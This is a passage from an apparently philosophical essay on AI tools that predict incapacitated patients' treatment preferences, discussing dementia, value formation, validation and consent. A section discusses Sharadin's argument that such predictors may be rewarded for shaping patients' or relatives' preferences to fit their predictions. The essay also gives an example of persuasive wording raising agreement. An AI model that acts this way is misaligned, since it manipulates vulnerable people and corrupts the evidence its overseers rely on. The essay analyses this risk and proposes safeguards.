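2. Before a transformative experience, they cannot know what that future would be like for them, so they cannot assign it a value.
3. The experience may also change their preferences, so they cannot assume that they will judge the result by the preferences they have now.
4. They therefore cannot make the choice in the usual way.

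Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

Step 2 looks too strong for many medical choices. Ruth could not know exactly what life without speech would be like, but people who have lost theirs could tell her a good deal, and Paul herself accepts that people can know some outcomes are terrible without trying them. Step 3 is harder to answer with testimony. Even if most people who lose their speech become content, Ruth might not want to become someone who was content without it.

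J. P. Bishop, as Earp and colleagues report, makes a related objection to the P4, that it would extend a patient's past in a straight line and miss transformations such as a spiritual insight. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on memories, but this only shows that families have the same difficulty. For Ruth, the difficulty depends on the decision. Her past is a reasonable guide to a decision about a few days on a ventilator, because that will probably not transform her. Permanent loss of speech might, which would make her past a less reliable guide.

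### Whether dementia leaves values to follow

The conflict between earlier and later wishes is sharpest in dementia. In *Life's Dominion*, Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture over and over. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document when she was well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

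Dworkin thought they should follow the document. On his account, Margo's critical interests depend on a view of her life as a whole. She can no longer form such a view, so her last judgement on the matter stands. Her present pleasures are real but belong to her experiential interests. Rebecca Dresser objected that Margo may have had no idea how content she would be, and that carers owe their concern to the person in front of them.

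Agnieszka Jaworska replies that valuing does not require a sense of one's whole life. She discusses Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who took part in research by the psychologist Steven Sabat. Dr B regarded the research as serious work and dismissed the day centre's activities as filler, which suggests that he still had standards and cared about meeting them. Jaworska argues that carers should help such patients live by the values they still hold, even when the patients can no longer work out how to do so. Dworkin's conclusion could still apply once the disease has destroyed the capacity to value.

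The dispute therefore depends partly on whether Margo only enjoys painting or still thinks that it would be a loss to stop caring about it. A model trained on what she wrote before her illness has no evidence on that point. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls the resulting mistake of presenting outdated values as current the "frozen self" error. He recommends that systems date each statement of a patient's values and update them as the illness progresses.

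Dates help when a healthy patient changes her mind, because everyone agrees that the newer view replaces the older one. They do not settle Margo's case, where following the latest evidence would favour antibiotics and counting only statements made with capacity would favour the document. Earp and colleagues aim at the values patients held when they were last autonomous, but add that people should also ask about current attitudes, which may matter in their own right. A tool for patients with dementia could report the two separately, because merging them into one prediction would mean taking a side in the dispute without anyone noticing.

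### Discovering a value or forming one

Even a patient with full capacity may not yet have the value a model is trying to find. Suppose an interviewer had asked Ruth, while she was well, whether she would live with a permanent breathing tube in her neck. She might have realised at once that she had always feared losing her voice. Or she might have had no idea, thought about it for ten minutes, and decided to refuse. In the first case she discovers a value, and in the second she forms one, or at least decides for the first time how her values compare.

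Her answer could sound the same whether she has discovered a value or formed a view on the spot, but other evidence would differ. A discovered value should help explain what she did before the interview, such as arranging her week around choir. It should also emerge if the interviewer asks in a different way. A view formed on the spot may depend on which considerations the interviewer mentions, much as pre-marked options changed what patients chose on advance directives. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change their minds about where to die.

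A value Ruth formed only when asked can still be real, and she could live by it for years. But if nothing about her settled the answer before she was asked, a system that predicted it correctly was not tracking a value she already held. An accurate output at that stage would have said that she had not decided, and listed the concerns likely to matter to her when she did.

Software that helps people plan can learn their views and help form them at the same time. *PreCare* (2025) describes three AI assistants that help people explore their values before completing a directive. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 participants in four workshops trained an agent to act as their proxy, and their agreement with it was 86.7%, the same figure that NUS Medicine gives for its early prototype. It is unclear from this figure whether the agent learned what participants already thought or participants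 settled on a view while training it. Researchers could test this by recording participants' answers beforehand and then randomly varying the agent's questions. If people who began with the same answers ended with different ones depending on the questions, the agent would be helping to form their views.

### Scoring a prediction against the recovered patient

Ruth will probably recover, so someone could ask her afterwards whether a prediction was right, as Earp and colleagues propose for tests of a P4. She would have had a real illness, unlike the healthy people in most studies.

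The wording of the question put to the patient would matter a great deal. A woman who could not bear a tube in her throat might say, without contradicting herself, that she would have refused the ventilator, that she is glad the doctors used it, and that she would refuse it again. Only the first answer is relevant to substituted judgement, and to give it she has to recall her earlier view while knowing how everything turned out.

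An invented example shows how this could mislead researchers. Doctors ventilate 100 patients, all of whom survive. Beforehand, 60 would have accepted ventilation and 40 would have refused it, but 15 of the 40 now say they would have accepted. Judged against the patients' current answers, a tool that had perfectly tracked their earlier values would score 85%, while one that also foresaw the changes of mind would score 100%, despite being wrong about what 15 people wanted at the time.

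The problem becomes dangerous if the predictions influence treatment. When a tool predicts refusal and doctors withhold treatment, the patient may die and never contradict the prediction. A tool that predicted refusal in every uncertain case could have an excellent record, because only patients predicted to accept would survive to be asked. Researchers running such a test should therefore keep the predictions from the doctors.

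Whether Ruth's earlier or later views are the right standard depends on why they differ. If she learned that the tube was easier to bear than she had feared, her later answer is good evidence of what she would have chosen with better information. If the illness changed what she cares about, her earlier values are the better guide to the decision doctors faced then. She has capacity again, so she can decide about any future treatment herself. A test should record her reasons as well as her "yes" or "no", because the answer alone would not distinguish these cases.

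### Predictions that change preferences

A tool that learns from patients' answers may also influence them. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, published in 2024, argues that this creates a moral problem specific to predictors built with machine learning:

1. A prediction is accurate when it matches the world, so a model can become more accurate either by changing its predictions or by changing the world.
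2. Training rewards accuracy and does not usually restrict how a model achieves it.
3. Predictions can change what people prefer. People tend to like what they see often, so a music service that predicts someone will like a song, and keeps playing it, can make the prediction come true.
4. A preference predictor may therefore have an incentive to make patients' preferences match its predictions, or to make them easier to predict.
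5. Nobody may shape a patient's preferences just to improve a model's accuracy.
6. Until researchers can show that a predictor has no such incentive, ethics boards should not allow them to test it on patients.

Here, "incentive" means that doing something would raise the model's score, not that the model wants anything. Sharadin accepts that some influence is unavoidable, because telling people they prefer something can make them prefer it, but he objects to influence that training rewards.

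Step 4 holds only under certain conditions. An incentive to influence people's answers arises when people see the predictions, their later answers count towards the score, and developers train or choose models by that score. Often, though, developers collect the answers first and then adjust a model to match them, so its predictions can't improve its score by changing the answers.

Suppose two versions of a tool each correctly predict what 70 out of 100 patients think. The second version words its predictions more persuasively, and 10 of the 30 patients it got wrong change their minds to match its predictions. Patients then agree with the first version 70% of the time and with the second 80%. A company that keeps the version patients agree with more often will keep the second, even if nobody there intended to influence anyone. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020), whose definition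 of an incentive Sharadin uses, showed in simulations that an outer process that selects among learning programs can encourage this sort of behaviour.

Developers can remove the reward by having patients answer before they see a prediction and scoring the model only against those answers. Sharadin writes that machine learning researchers have no way to identify when a model lacks the incentive. That seems too pessimistic for a model trained once on answers from people who had never seen its predictions, but it is fair for a system that keeps learning from its own users, whose answers may already reflect its earlier predictions.

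The argument hardly applies to patients who are already unconscious. A prediction cannot change what someone in a coma prefers or what she wrote in her letters, but it can affect the people around her. If training counted agreement from Ruth's daughter as success, it would reward the system for persuading her, and she might come to remember her mother differently. Predictions can also affect patients with dementia, who may go along with whatever a confident voice tells them they want. The risk is largest when healthy people use such a tool to plan ahead, because others will later rely on their answers as evidence.

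### Why a correct prediction is not consent

Asking patients to check a model while they still have capacity might seem to solve several of these problems at once. The case for asking them starts with an objection to prediction itself. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that giving patients the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy.

The difference is easy to see when doctors could have asked the patient. A surgeon who repairs a small hernia while removing Ruth's gallbladder should have asked her first, even if the surgeon correctly predicted that she would agree. If correct predictions counted as patients' own decisions, doctors with an accurate tool would have less reason to ask anyone. Annoni likewise warns that extending agency beyond first-person decisions causes problems for ordinary clinical practice. He still thinks other goods could justify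 the P4, such as honouring a patient's unique identity or easing the burden on surrogates.

Defenders of the P4 can reply that the surgeon's fault was to bypass a patient who could have answered, and that an unconscious patient cannot be asked. Earp and colleagues describe substituted judgement as respecting people on the basis of their former autonomy, by tying care to the values they held when they were last autonomous.

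Annoni is right that Ruth exercises no autonomy when software predicts her choice, but Earp and colleagues are also right that her history gives doctors a reason to treat her differently from someone else with pneumonia. In practice, the two views differ over how much authority a prediction has. If it is only evidence about who Ruth was, it cannot override a decision she made herself, however accurate the tool is on average.

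In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, a 2025 response to Annoni, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya proposed a living will assisted by a P4. People would formally consent to using a P4 while they still have capacity, then check that the living will fits their values and preferences as these evolve. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya think handing decisions over to a P4 completely and without checks would be "AI paternalism". Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested a similar use, in which a P4 fills in a draft directive for the person to edit or approve.

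A patient could approve either particular answers or the tool itself. If she approves particular answers, such as refusing a permanent breathing tube, she has in effect written a directive, with a directive's authority in the situations it covers. If she approves the tool, and so whatever it later predicts, she has done something closer to appointing a surrogate. Her approval then covers situations she never considered, but she has made no decision about them. Annoni could fairly say that she exercises her autonomy only in choosing the tool. The same is true when she appoints her daughter as her surrogate, and most people think that appointment deserves respect.

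### Whether confirmation is only another stated preference

A sceptic can object that the patient's approval is just another stated preference about the options in front of her. If "no machines" was ambiguous and open to change, a tick beside "I agree with this prediction" is too.

A patient's confirmation has the usual weaknesses as evidence, and it is also a response to a draft in which every option is already marked. Patients given pre-marked directives seldom reconsidered their choices afterwards. Suppose a model is right about 80 of the 100 cases it shows a patient. If she notices every error, she approves 80. If she misses half the errors, she approves 90, so a less careful check makes the model look more accurate. Even careful approval of 20 cases out of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, and that assumes the 20 were typical of the situations that will arise. Earp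 and colleagues add that people planning their care may present a more acceptable version of themselves, perhaps by stressing religion or family.

But a patient's approval can authorise a plan, which further evidence cannot do. Ruth was not instructing anyone when she said "no machines" in the car. If she signs a plan that refuses a permanent breathing tube and allows a ventilator for a week, she tells others what they may do. Like a signed consent form, the plan would have that authority even if her daughter learned nothing new from it.

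Checking also lets her correct the model where it is wrong. Suppose a P4 trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse even three days on a ventilator. An interviewer might never have thought to ask about this, but she would see the mistake when she checked the draft. The system should ask for her answer before showing its prediction, so that the developers get an answer the prediction has not influenced.

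Her reasons are more useful than a correction or a tick alone. If she deletes the refusal and writes that she could bear the tube as long as it came out again, others can apply that condition to a feeding tube or dialysis. They can also tell when her approval no longer holds, for example if the doctors stop expecting the tube to come out.

Ruth cannot learn from confirmation what life without speech would be like, so Paul's problem remains. She could still say which version of herself others should follow, for instance by writing, "If I have lost my speech and seem content, go by how I am then." Margo could have written the same, or asked others to go by her earlier wishes. Dworkin would follow either instruction. Jaworska would probably doubt that the second could override values Margo still held. Either instruction would remove any doubt about what Margo had wanted while well, but leave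 open how much authority that has over her now.

Patients also need to renew any approval they give. Ahmad proposes letting patients periodically review, update or withdraw their data. The research on stability suggests prompting them to do so after events that tend to change people's minds, such as a hospital stay, a new prognosis or a death in the family.

The remedy depends on people taking part while they are well, and decades of effort to persuade people to write directives have had limited success, according to Earp and colleagues. Earp and colleagues hope that a draft completed by a P4 would make it easier. Sharadin favours strong incentives, such as requiring a directive for publicly subsidised non-emergency care. Ruth talked about machines for years without writing anything down, and she might never have checked a model either.
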